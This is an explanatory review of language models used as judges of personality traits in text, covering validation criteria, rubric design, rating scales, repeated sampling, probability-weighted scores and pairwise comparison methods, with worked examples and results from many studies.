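# Language models as judges of personality in text

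## What a trait judge measures and what its scores are checked against

A trait judge is a language model prompted to rate how strongly a text expresses a personality trait. Researchers use trait judges on human writing, such as posts and essays, and on the output of other language models. Most of this work uses the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality dimensions: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and reliability), extraversion (energy and sociability), agreeableness (kindness and sympathy) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress). Some psychologists score neuroticism in reverse and call it emotional stability.

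Suppose a user asks a model which train to catch, and the model replies, "Take the 8:10. The 8:40 leaves you six minutes to change, and I'd hate for you to miss the wedding! Both routes are below." A judge scoring from 1 to 5 might give this reply openness 3, conscientiousness 5, extraversion 3, agreeableness 4 and neuroticism 2. These scores directly describe trait expression, which is how strongly each trait shows in those few sentences. Whether they also describe something lasting about the writer is a separate question.

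### From questionnaires to rated text

Psychologists usually measure a trait by self-report, in which people answer a questionnaire about themselves, or by observer rating, in which someone else rates them. A trait judge is a kind of observer. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), a paper on controlling model behaviour, adds a third method, direct observation, which is a record of what someone does across structured situations.

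Much of the research on the personality of language models has relied on self-report, in which researchers give a model a questionnaire written for people and read the answers as they would a person's. The method takes little effort, and the same model returns broadly the same profile each time. However, these profiles are only weakly linked to models' behaviour, whereas *Your LLM, Your Style* cites evidence that people's Big Five self-reports predict mortality, divorce and occupational attainment. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' self-reported traits with their behaviour in five tasks and found that the expected associations appeared at near-chance rates in small and mid-sized models and only sporadically in frontier ones. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) came to a similar conclusion about realistic conversations with users.

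Those results could arise because questionnaires written for people ask about the wrong things, even if models can describe their own behaviour well enough. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers fell into five stable traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models then produced 2,500 replies to everyday prompts. Three language-model judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a subset of 300.

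Contreras compared the sources by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores have a perfect positive linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation. Human and judge ratings of the models correlated .51 on average, while self-reports and human ratings correlated .09. Part of the gap may come from the survey format, since direct statements and short scenarios about the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated orders. This hardly affects the choice of instrument, because finding out how a model comes across requires looking at what it writes.

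### Three criteria

Researchers commonly check a judge's trait ratings against one of three criteria: self-report, human perception or the intended trait level. In the train example, where the reply scored 5 for conscientiousness, they could give the model that wrote the reply a questionnaire and see whether it also reports high conscientiousness. They could compare the score with the average rating from human readers. Or, if their prompt had told the model to be highly conscientious, they could compare the score with that instruction. A judge's good result on one criterion doesn't show that it will do well on the others. For example, a judge that recovers students' self-reports from their essays has not been shown to rate a chatbot's text as human readers would. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, similarly argue that using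 models to measure people, using them to simulate people and measuring the models themselves call for different evaluation standards.

In the data from Contreras, the judges' ratings of guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse) correlated .63 with human ratings but −.11 with the rated models' self-reports. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report put it slightly below average in guardedness, while human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average. A researcher who checked the judges only against self-reports would have rejected them, even though they agreed with human raters.

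Responsiveness carries the opposite risk. The judges' scores correlated .53 with self-report, but human ratings of the same replies correlated only .18 with it. Without the human ratings, the .53 would have looked like good evidence that the self-reports were sound. Contreras treats the difference as suggestive because it rests on 25 models and one uncorrected significance test.

The intended trait level is also an imperfect standard for checking a judge's scores, because a model may not write as its prompt directs. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 hold 1,080 dialogues in English and 1,080 in Japanese. They varied the trait in the prompt, the model's role (chat partner, salesperson or customer) and its style (emotional, rational or unspecified), and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the dialogues. In English casual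 chat, style accounted for about 64% of the variation in judged conscientiousness and the trait instruction for about 7%. For neuroticism, the instruction accounted for about 73% and style for about 7%. An emotional style lowered the conscientiousness score even when the prompt had asked for a conscientious speaker.

When a judge's score differs from the intended trait level, the judge may have read the text correctly and the writing model may have failed to express that level. The mismatch alone doesn't show whether the writing model or the judge was wrong, but human readers of the same text can help determine this.

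### Perceived personality

*Accurate Personality Judgment*, a summary by the psychologist David Funder, defines traits as patterns of thought, emotion and behaviour that stay fairly consistent over time and across situations. A person who writes an essay has such traits, but a language model that writes a reply may not. The model that Nagao and colleagues tested, given no trait in its prompt, scored as more conscientious when it played a salesperson and more open when it chatted freely.

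This is not decisive, since people also shift with their roles, as Nagao and colleagues point out. Observers can also see differences between models. In Contreras, for example, the human ratings of guardedness were the most repeatable of the five. But a model can have a stable tendency to refuse requests without having an anxious or careful character.

Many authors therefore claim to measure only perceived personality. Nagao and colleagues say that they estimate the traits a reader would perceive, not the model's "true" personality. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but testing it requires comparing the judge's scores with human readers' impressions. Nagao and colleagues compared their judge with a second one, OpenAI's o3-mini, and they acknowledge that agreement between two models does not establish agreement with human readers.

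### Which traits an observer can see

Human observers also make mistakes, and psychologists have studied for decades when their judgments are accurate. Funder's realistic accuracy model breaks a correct judgment into four steps. The person must do something relevant to the trait, the behaviour must be available to the observer, and the observer must detect it and then use it correctly. The train reply fails at the first step for openness, because advice on a timetable gives a curious writer little chance to show curiosity. The 3 in the example may mean "average" or "no evidence".

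Judges and people can also differ at the last step, when they read the same replies but weight length differently. In the data from Contreras, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated .87 with the number of words in a reply, compared with .44 for the human ratings.

In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire proposed that people judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, and that others judge them better on traits that carry a strong judgment of worth, such as intellect, because self-regard biases how people see themselves. Vazire described the tests in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010). To measure anxiety, for example, coders counted nervous movements in videos of participants giving a speech about their own bodies to a stern experimenter. Self-ratings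 were more accurate than friends' ratings for anxiety and self-esteem, friends' ratings were more accurate for intelligence and creativity, and neither was more accurate for talkativeness or assertiveness.

Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, pooled 263 samples covering about 44,000 people. Their averages vary with the trait and with the information available to the observer. The figures below are for single raters, before any statistical correction.

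| Trait | Any two observers of the same kind | Two strangers given only text | Self and stranger | Self and family member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .43 | .23 | .22 | .48 |
| Conscientiousness | .36 | .13 | .13 | .42 |
| Openness | .32 | .11 | .12 | .43 |
| Agreeableness | .32 | .18 | .09 | .37 |
| Emotional stability | .33 | .09 | .08 | .43 |

Extraversion comes first in every column because it consists largely of visible behaviour. Emotional stability and openness concern feelings and thoughts, which people tend to share only with those close to them. Agreeableness has a different problem. Connelly and Ones suggest that how agreeable someone seems depends on how much the rater likes them.

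A judge reading one post is like the stranger with only text, so a modest correlation with the author's self-report may be due to missing information in the post rather than poor judgment. The text figures are rough, though, because each is based on three or four samples and about 240 people.

This order of visibility can differ in text from models. A model told to be anxious, tense and worrying produces text that expresses worry openly, whereas people keep their worries to themselves. The two judges that Nagao and colleagues compared agreed most on neuroticism, at .90, and least on agreeableness, at .50.

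### Reading an agreement figure

*The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, explains a correlation of .30 using a group of 200 people, half of whom call themselves high on a trait and half low. Observers whose ratings correlate .30 with those self-judgments would place 65% of the people correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

Correlation ignores whether one set of scores is consistently higher or lower than another. Vazire found that friends and family rated participants more favorably than the participants rated themselves. Those ratings were too high, but they still identified the most creative and intelligent participants better than the self-ratings did. For example, if human readers give three texts 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect even though the judge scores every text one point higher. Other statistics treat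 that difference in other ways.

| Statistic | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (Pearson) | Whether scores rise and fall together along a straight line | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | Whether both raters put the texts in the same order | 1.00 |
| Kappa | How often raters give the identical score, beyond chance | −.29 |
| Weighted kappa (squared distances) | The same, with partial credit for near misses | .57 |
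| Intraclass correlation, consistency | Share of rating variation due to real differences between texts, ignoring a constant gap between raters | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | The same share, with the constant gap counted as error | .67 |

Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. In the example, the raters never agree exactly, and chance would produce agreement two times in nine, so kappa is negative. A researcher can use this judge to rank models, but not to report that a model scores 4 out of 5 for agreeableness.

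Correlations also depend on how widely the scores spread. If nearly every text is agreeable, two judges can give similar scores and still correlate weakly. The two judges in Nagao and colleagues had their lowest correlation on agreeableness, yet their average scores for each condition typically differed by only 0.3 points. On extraversion, their scores correlated at .82, but the averages typically differed by almost 0.6 points.

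Reliability is the share of variation in a score that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. Averaging over more raters raises it. Connelly and Ones calculate that when one rater's reliability is .30, a typical value for personality, it takes ten raters for the average rating's reliability to pass .80. High reliability does not guarantee accuracy, because raters who share a stereotype can agree and still be wrong.

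Low reliability does guarantee low correlations, since noise in either measure hides part of any real relationship. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

In Contreras, self-reported verbosity correlated .40 with human ratings. The human ratings had a reliability of only .31, while the self-reports were almost perfectly repeatable. Correcting for the raters' unreliability means dividing .40 by the square root of .31, about .56, which gives roughly .71. The same correction moved the correlation for guardedness only from −.14 to −.18, so noisy raters do not explain why self-report failed there. The 95% interval around the original .40 ran from −.18 to .70, and dividing by .56 widens it proportionally, so the corrected estimate is no more certain.

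The result also depends on which reliability goes into the formula. Connelly and Ones found that self-ratings of extraversion correlated .41 with one observer's ratings. Correcting for how much each rater's answers change over time raises this to .51. If the correction is instead for disagreement between observers, applied only to the observer's ratings, the correlation rises to .77. This estimates how well self-ratings would match the pooled ratings of an unlimited number of observers, while a single observer's ratings still correlate .41 with self-ratings.

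## Rubrics, scales and how a score is read off the model

Some of the noise in a judge's scores comes from how researchers obtain them. A language model answers a prompt with text, which the researcher turns into a number. That number can change with the definition of the trait, the scale, the number of traits per request and the extraction method, even when the judge and the rated text stay the same.

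### One rating from start to finish

The researcher first decides what text the judge will read. A model's reply usually needs to appear with the user's question, because a reply such as "Take the 8:10" reveals little on its own. With human writing, the main choice is how much to include. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of Chinese counselling dialogues in which trait predictions became stable only when the model had at least 30% of a dialogue.

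In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal activations while it generates text. They had GPT-4.1 mini score the humour in the steered replies, telling it to look for jokes, puns, wordplay and a playful tone. The judge had to answer with a number from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present), or with "REFUSAL" if the steered model had declined to answer.

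Anchors are descriptions attached to points on a scale. Izawa and colleagues anchored only the two ends of their trait scale, so the judge has no description of what a score such as 60 means. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study of judges that rate general answer quality, uses a 0–100 scale with anchors for five bands, from 0–20 up to 81–100.

Some prompts also include worked examples, texts shown with the scores they should receive. These can show the judge how strict to be, but incidental features, such as the length of the top-scoring example, may also influence its scores. Many trait judges are given no examples. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 tried only one example per prompt because using more risked exceeding the input limit. Current models accept far longer inputs.

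The researcher may also ask the model for reasoning. Because a model writes from beginning to end, the reasoning can influence the score only if it comes first. The evidence that reasoning improves trait ratings is weak. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025), three models rated 555 interviews with people who had also completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. Reasoning brought the overall distribution of the predictions somewhat closer to that of the self-reports but did not make the trait predictions more accurate.

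Finally, a program extracts the score from the judge's answer, a step called parsing. If the judge writes "On a scale of 1 to 5, I'd give this a 4", a program that takes the first digit will record a 1. A fixed format, such as a last line with only the score, prevents most of these errors. The researcher also needs a rule for refusals and unusable answers. Discarding them can distort the results if the judge fails more often on some kinds of text than others.

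### A vague rubric and a fuller one

A minimal rubric for the train reply might be:

> Rate how conscientious this text is, from 1 to 5.

Suppose a second model answers the same question with a neat bulleted list of both trains and "Enjoy the wedding!", but doesn't mention the six-minute change. Without breaking the rubric, one judge might give it a 4 for its tidy layout and another a 2 for missing the most important detail. If the text is "My sister irons her socks", a judge might rate the sister instead of the writer. If the text is just "Yes", the judge still has to choose a number and will probably pick an ambiguous 3.

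A fuller rubric deals with each of these cases:

> Rate how strongly the reply expresses conscientiousness in its writer, not in anyone it describes. Conscientious writing shows planning, attention to relevant details and follow-through. Ignore length, layout and friendliness.
>
> 1: Careless throughout; leaves the task undone.
> 2: Does the basic task but misses an important detail.
> 3: Handles the important details but does not plan ahead.
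> 4: Handles the details and shows some planning.
> 5: Handles the details, anticipates problems and helps prevent them.
> N: Too little evidence to judge.
>
> Give one sentence of evidence, then write the score alone on the last line.

With the extra detail, the original reply now scores 5 because it includes a warning about the tight connection, the bulleted list scores 2, and "Yes" is marked N. But a judge that ignores layout will miss some of the orderliness that many psychologists count as part of conscientiousness. Two researchers with equally clear rubrics can therefore measure somewhat different things under the same trait name, so a score is hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it.

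This kind of ambiguity may explain why the three judges in Contreras agreed poorly on deference. Their ratings correlated at .32 on average, below the .65 threshold Contreras had set in advance. Contreras suggests that the line between deferring to a user and offering a judgment depends on unstated conversational norms, which may differ from judge to judge.

### Minimal and enriched prompts

Di Cursi and colleagues tested whether more detail helps. They asked models whether each Big Five trait was present (1) or absent (0) in three kinds of text: 2,467 stream-of-consciousness essays, the combined Facebook updates of about 250 people, and 14,221 Reddit posts with a median length of 25 words. They then compared the answers with the writers' trait labels.

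The minimal prompt contained the name of the trait and an instruction to answer with a single digit. The enriched prompt added a description of the trait, typical characteristics from a public pool of questionnaire items, and lists of adjectives. Four small open models (Phi-3, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters) received both prompts. GPT-4 received only a minimal prompt, worded slightly differently. The combinations of model, dataset, trait and prompt made up 135 experiments, 75 with a minimal prompt and 60 with the enriched one.

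The clearest benefit of the enriched prompt was fewer invalid answers. With the minimal prompt, Phi-3 gave invalid answers for 80% to 85% of the essays, because it either misunderstood the task or declined for lack of context. With the enriched prompt it gave none, but Llama 3.1's invalid answers on Reddit posts rose from under 0.5% to about 2%. GPT-4 failed on about 1% of the essays and 5% of the Reddit posts, and the failures that Di Cursi and colleagues inspected came from its safety filters.

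The valid answers were poor with either prompt. Accuracy alone can hide this, because about 82% of the Reddit posts carried the label "not conscientious" and a judge that always answered 0 would be right about all of them. Di Cursi and colleagues therefore calculated separate F1 scores for "present" and "absent". An F1 score combines the share of relevant texts that a judge finds with the share of its findings that are right. Only 13 of the 135 experiments reached .5 on both scores, six with the minimal prompt and seven with the enriched one. The best result was Mistral's detection of agreeableness in Facebook updates, at about .6 on both. No model consistently beat the systems that researchers had built before large language models.

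The enriched prompt also made the models more likely to say that a trait was present. They correctly identified more writers who had the trait, but also attributed it to more writers who did not. This sometimes helped by offsetting an opposite bias, as it did for Mistral's best result. The published template may be one cause, because it pairs the answer 1 with long descriptions and the answer 0 with only a list of adjectives. In a 700-word essay, a model can nearly always find something that fits a long description. Di Cursi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but describing low and high levels of a trait equally fully can reduce the risk.

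The task also didn't match the criterion. To avoid refusals, the minimal prompt instructed the open models to evaluate "the content of the text, not the person", but the labels described the person. Some apparent errors may be correct readings of texts in which the author's trait didn't show.

These models were old or small by late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence about current judges. Invalid answers are now easier to prevent. It is unclear whether enriched prompts still cause the bias. The study never gave GPT-4 an enriched prompt, so it can't answer this question even for that model.

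### Sensitivity to small changes in wording

Prompts can also differ in ways that should not matter. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) made three altered copies of each judging prompt, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. Seven models then used all four versions to rate summaries, dialogues, chatbot replies and images.

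To analyse the ratings, Choi and colleagues used item response theory, which psychologists developed to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here each text has one underlying level of quality, θ, and each version of the prompt has its own thresholds for awarding each score:

probability of a score of at least *k* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

In this formula, β_k is the level at which a text has an even chance of scoring *k* or higher, and α is how sharply the judge separates texts on either side of that level. Suppose a text's θ is 1, the judge's α is 2, and β_4, the threshold for a 4, is 0.5. The text then has a 73% chance of scoring 4 or 5. If a typo in the prompt raises the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%, although the text hasn't changed.

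Choi and colleagues summarised the differences between the four versions as a single number and treated values up to 0.10 as stable. No model was acceptably consistent on every criterion. On the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.06 and GPT-4o mini 0.60, so a cheaper judge can be much more sensitive to trivial edits.

More detailed instructions generally made the ratings of dialogues more stable. For naturalness, GPT-4o's instability figure fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions, and to 0.01 when the judge also reasoned first. Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-4o mini, whose figure rose from 0.21 to 0.47 on naturalness and worsened on the other four criteria. Stable ratings can still be inaccurate, because a detailed prompt can produce the same bias every time, as the results of Di Cursi and colleagues suggest.

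### Global ratings and questionnaire items

With the sample rubric, the judge gives one global rating. A researcher can instead have the judge answer each item of a personality questionnaire about the writer, then average the answers. In *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (2025), for example, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini inferred answers to the ten-item Big Five Inventory from interviews, so trait scores could come from those answers as well as from direct ratings.

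That questionnaire has two items per trait, one of which is reverse-scored. Suppose a judge gives a writer 4 out of 5 for "outgoing, sociable" and 2 for "reserved". Reversing the second score (6 − 2) gives 4, so the average for extraversion is 4. A judge that tends to agree with every statement might give 4 to both items. Reversing the second score then gives 2, and the average is 3, the midpoint of the scale, so the tendency cancels out, which can't happen with a single global rating.

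Averaging also reduces random error, and longer questionnaires reduce it further. The full version of the current inventory has 12 items per trait. But the gain depends on the errors being independent. If the judge forms one impression of the writer and answers all 12 items from it, the average is hardly better than a single rating. Many items also concern things that a short text cannot show. For example, a reply about trains doesn't indicate whether its writer tends to be lazy, so an item about laziness adds a guess to the average.

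The available results do not make a strong case for using questionnaire items. Di Cursi and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which GPT-3 predicted traits from Facebook posts using trait descriptions, word lists or questionnaire items. A conventional regression model did better than GPT-3 except in some cases with questionnaire items. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* used both items and direct trait ratings, and no correlation with self-report exceeded .27. Items may help a judge, but only to use evidence that is already in the text.

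### One call for all traits or one call for each

Early trait judges often rated all traits at once. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes a prompt that asks only for scores from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five. This takes a single call, but the judge writes the scores in sequence, so its openness score can influence the conscientiousness score that follows. Scoring each trait in a separate call prevents this, and some researchers recommend it to limit the halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every trait score.

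Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that judging each criterion in a separate call multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria but raises the cost by far less. They ran three recent judges on material that included student essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, with the criteria judged separately and together. Their main conclusions, which concerned how these judges compare with cheaper classifiers, were the same both ways. Individual scores could still have changed, and none of the criteria were personality traits. For a trait judge, the safest course is to rate a sample of texts both ways and check whether the correlations between traits change.

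### How many points the scale should have

A short scale hides differences between texts, while a long one requires distinctions that the judge can't make reliably. Choi and colleagues compared three-, five- and seven-point scales for rating dialogues. They estimated what share of the variation in the underlying levels reflected real differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates. For naturalness, this share ranged across the seven judges from .57 to .87 on the three-point scale, from .91 to .95 on the five-point scale and from .81 to .95 on the seven-point scale. Five points clearly worked better than three, but seven brought no consistent further gain.

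*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between models and people on three scales. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items on each scale. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was .853 on a 0–5 scale, .840 on 0–100 and .805 on 0–10. These differences are modest, and the order varied by task, with 0–10 doing best for open-ended chatbot answers. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study compared numerical ranges rather than the number of categories.

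The type of task made a larger difference. When the same model rated the same items on all three scales, its scores agreed at about .95 for toxicity and moral choices but at only .74 for chatbot answers. Rating personality is probably more like rating chatbot answers, so a trait score of 3 out of 5 from one study is not interchangeable with 60 out of 100 from another.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) treats a judge's fine-grained scores as unreliable and uses the judge only to sort texts into three groups. Even this coarse filter did not fully match human labels. Its precision was .79 (the share of the judge's selections that were right) and its recall was .82 (the share of the right texts that it selected).

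### What repeated runs show

A judge can give the same text different scores for the same prompt, because models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model picks the most probable word each time.

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate each chatbot reply ten times at a temperature of 0.7. For the most consistent models, 70% to 80% of the ratings matched the most frequent rating for that reply, compared with 40% to 50% for the least consistent.

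Setting the temperature to zero mostly hides the uncertainty. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, asked three models whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. They compared a single run, a majority vote over three runs and a run with no random sampling. The figures below give accuracy against human labels, weighting the two classes equally.

| Judge | Single run | Majority of three | No sampling |
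|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Without sampling, each judge would give the same answer every time but be slightly less accurate than an average single run with sampling. The majority vote was the most accurate for all three judges, but only by one to three percentage points.

For numerical scores, the equivalent of a majority vote is an average. If repeats differ only by random error, the reliability of the average follows a standard formula:

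reliability of the average = *n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one run and *n* is the number of runs. For example, in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. One run had a reliability of .748. The formula predicts .937 for the average of five, which is the figure the paper reports.

Whether this much precision is necessary depends on the comparison. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored 200 answers per task ten times. The remaining uncertainty was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. A researcher who wants to show that a prompt made a model slightly more agreeable is also trying to detect a difference about as large as the uncertainty.

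Repeated scoring does not correct errors that recur in every run. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs came from the chosen temperature of 0.7. Changing the temperature to zero moved the judges' average scores by less than 1% of the scale, so it did not correct judges that were too harsh. Averaging a harsh judge's scores over several runs makes the estimate more precise, but it is still too low. The interview ratings in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* had the same weakness, as they were highly repeatable but only weakly related to self-reports.

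### Scoring from token probabilities

Repeated runs estimate something that the model has already calculated. Before it writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A researcher with access to these probabilities can take those for the valid scores, rescale them to add up to 1 and calculate their average:

score = sum of (each valid score × its probability) ÷ sum of the probabilities of all valid scores

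Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities when rating the conscientiousness of two replies from 1 to 5:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Other tokens | Most probable score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | .10 | .60 | .20 | .10 | 4 | 4.11 |
| Reply B | .30 | .55 | .05 | .10 | 4 | 3.72 |

For reply A, the calculation is (3 × .10 + 4 × .60 + 5 × .20) ÷ .90 = 4.11. Dividing by .90 corrects for the probability that the judge gave to tokens that are not scores. Without this step, reply A would get 3.70, and a judge that was more likely to start with a word such as "Score" would seem to give lower ratings.

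At a temperature of zero, both replies score 4, so the researcher can't tell which ranks higher. If the researcher draws one score at random for each reply from the rescaled probabilities, the replies tie 46% of the time and reply B scores higher 11% of the time. The weighted scores put A above B in every run. Weighted scores rarely tie because two texts seldom produce exactly the same probabilities, whereas whole-number scores have only five possible values.

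Judges often give two replies the same score. Girrbach and colleagues gave judges pairs of chatbot replies, one of which GPT-4 had preferred, and had them score each reply separately. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred reply higher in 50.1% of pairs, the same in 42.5% and lower in 7.4%. On a ten-point scale, ties fell to about 27%, but the share of pairs in which the preferred reply scored lower rose to 12%.

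Probability weighting did better than a longer scale. Across ten sets of paired replies, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 76% with ordinary ten-point scores to 80%. It helped the model order similar texts but barely changed the average correlation with reference ratings, which was .60 with weighting and .61 without.

The method can also fail. For Qwen3 14B, weighting lowered the accuracy on pairs from 74% to 64% and the correlation with reference ratings from .53 to .29, because the model's probabilities poorly reflected its judgments. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, did not follow the new prompt and gave no usable scores. A researcher should therefore compare weighted scores with ordinary ones on a sample before relying on them.

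Izawa and colleagues used this approach for their 0–100 trait scores, averaging the whole numbers from 0 to 100 among the 20 most likely tokens, with weights from the model's output. This works with OpenAI's models because each of those numbers is a single token. In a model that splits 85 into "8" and "5", 8 and 85 start with the same token, so a scale from 1 to 5 is safer.

The decimals in a weighted score can also suggest more precision than anyone has tested. Izawa and colleagues checked their judge against three people, who agreed with it on 92.8% of pairs. But in each pair, the judge had scored one text above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. The check shows that the judge can tell a strongly humorous reply from a nearly humourless one, but it didn't test whether the judge can tell a reply that scores 70 from one that scores 75.

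When a judge reasons before scoring, the weighted score is little different from an ordinary one, because once the judge has written "This reply is very careful, so it deserves a 5", nearly all the probability goes to 5. The uncertainty is now in which reasons the judge happened to write, so the researcher has to run the judge several times and average the results to capture it. The same approach works when a provider does not reveal token probabilities. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe an earlier study that sampled 20 scores from GPT-4 for each text at a temperature of 1.

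## Comparing two texts instead of scoring one

A researcher can show the judge two texts and ask which one shows more of a trait, which removes the need for a rating scale. Psychologists have used such comparisons since Louis Thurstone's work in 1927. *A Wide Evaluation of ChatGPT on Affective Computing Tasks* (2023) describes an early version for language models, in which ChatGPT read two texts and named the one that expressed a Big Five trait more intensely. The researchers chose pairs because scores depend on the scale and on how the original annotators used it. In other forced-choice tasks, the judge picks a match, for example between a life story and a personality profile.

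To compare the two replies about trains, the judge only has to decide whether the warning about the tight connection is more conscientious than the tidy list, not whether the better reply deserves a 4 or a 5.

### From choices to a scale

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns many such choices into one score per text:

probability that text *i* beats text *j* = e^(z_i) ÷ (e^(z_i) + e^(z_j))

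Here z is a text's position on the trait. Only the difference between two scores matters, because the odds of *i* beating *j* are e^(z_i − z_j). Suppose a researcher collects 15 choices for each pair of three replies:

| Pair | Choices | Odds | Difference in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 to 5 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| B and C | 10 to 5 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| A and C | 12 to 3 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |

The difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C equals the difference between A and C, so the model fits perfectly. With the average score set to zero, A scores 0.69, B scores 0 and C scores −0.69.

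Scores rarely fit real choices exactly. If A had beaten C only 9 to 6, no three scores would reproduce every result, and the researcher would look for the scores that make all 45 choices most probable. These are 0.37 for A, 0 for B and −0.37 for C, which imply about 8.9 wins for A over B, 8.9 for B over C and 10.1 for A over C.

If A won every time, its best-fitting score would be infinite, so the comparisons must include some disagreement. Researchers often avoid this problem by scoring the source of the texts instead of each text. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025), several personas wrote abstracts of the same research, a judge chose the abstract with the stronger claims, and each persona received one score from all its comparisons. Researchers can also use the judge's probability of choosing each text instead of a win or loss.

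Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, change after every comparison. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) used them to rank conversations by how well one speaker made the other feel heard, based on 50,000 choices by GPT-4o. Each conversation started at 1,000 points. When two conversations had equal ratings, 16 points moved from the loser to the winner. Fewer points moved when the higher-rated conversation won.

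Scoring 100 texts takes 100 judgments, but comparing every pair takes 4,950. Researchers can compare only a sample of the pairs, as long as those comparisons link all the texts. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which simple win counts did almost as well as the Bradley-Terry model when every pair was available, but Bradley-Terry did slightly better when only some were.

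### What cancels out and what remains

If a harsh judge takes one point off every reply, replies that deserve 4 and 3 get 3 and 2, and the first still wins. In the model, a constant severity *c* cancels: (z_A − c) − (z_B − c) = z_A − z_B.

Subtracting ordinary scores can have the same effect, as Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) found in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*. They generated 9,000 dialogues in which one model played a user with an assigned personality and another played a booking assistant for hotels or restaurants. They gave the assistant either no information about the user's personality, instructions to adapt to whatever it detected, or the assigned trait. Two judges then rated how well the assistant had adapted on a scale from 1 to 5.

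Gemma 4 gave assistants with no information about the user an average score of 1.38, while GPT-5 mini gave them 3.06. The gap varied by trait because GPT-5 mini scored calm, organised assistants higher when the user was stable, conscientious or introverted. The two judges' raw scores correlated at only .15, but the amount by which knowing the trait raised their scores correlated at .92 across the ten traits.

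A stereotype doesn't cancel out in this way, because it affects the two texts differently. A judge that treats long replies as conscientious favors the longer reply in every pair. Adding judges with the same stereotype only makes the wrong result look more certain.

Comparing texts may strengthen the influence of irrelevant features. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge pairs of chatbot replies, then rewrote each losing reply to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored the replies separately. Some rewrites may have improved the reply, and a seven-point scale can hide small changes, so the figures don't measure bias alone. They are still a reason for caution when judging personality, because an assertive tone is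 evidence of extraversion but could distract a judge assessing conscientiousness.

Different judges tend to agree more about pairs. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) estimated the limit on how reliably one judge could distinguish between AI systems, given unlimited questions. When judges scored single replies, the limit was .60 to .79 across four sets of questions for nine judges, and .80 to .93 for the six current ones. In a smaller trial with pairs, it was .99 (interval .93 to 1.00). This is a good reason to use pairs for ranking, although judges with a shared bias would also agree.

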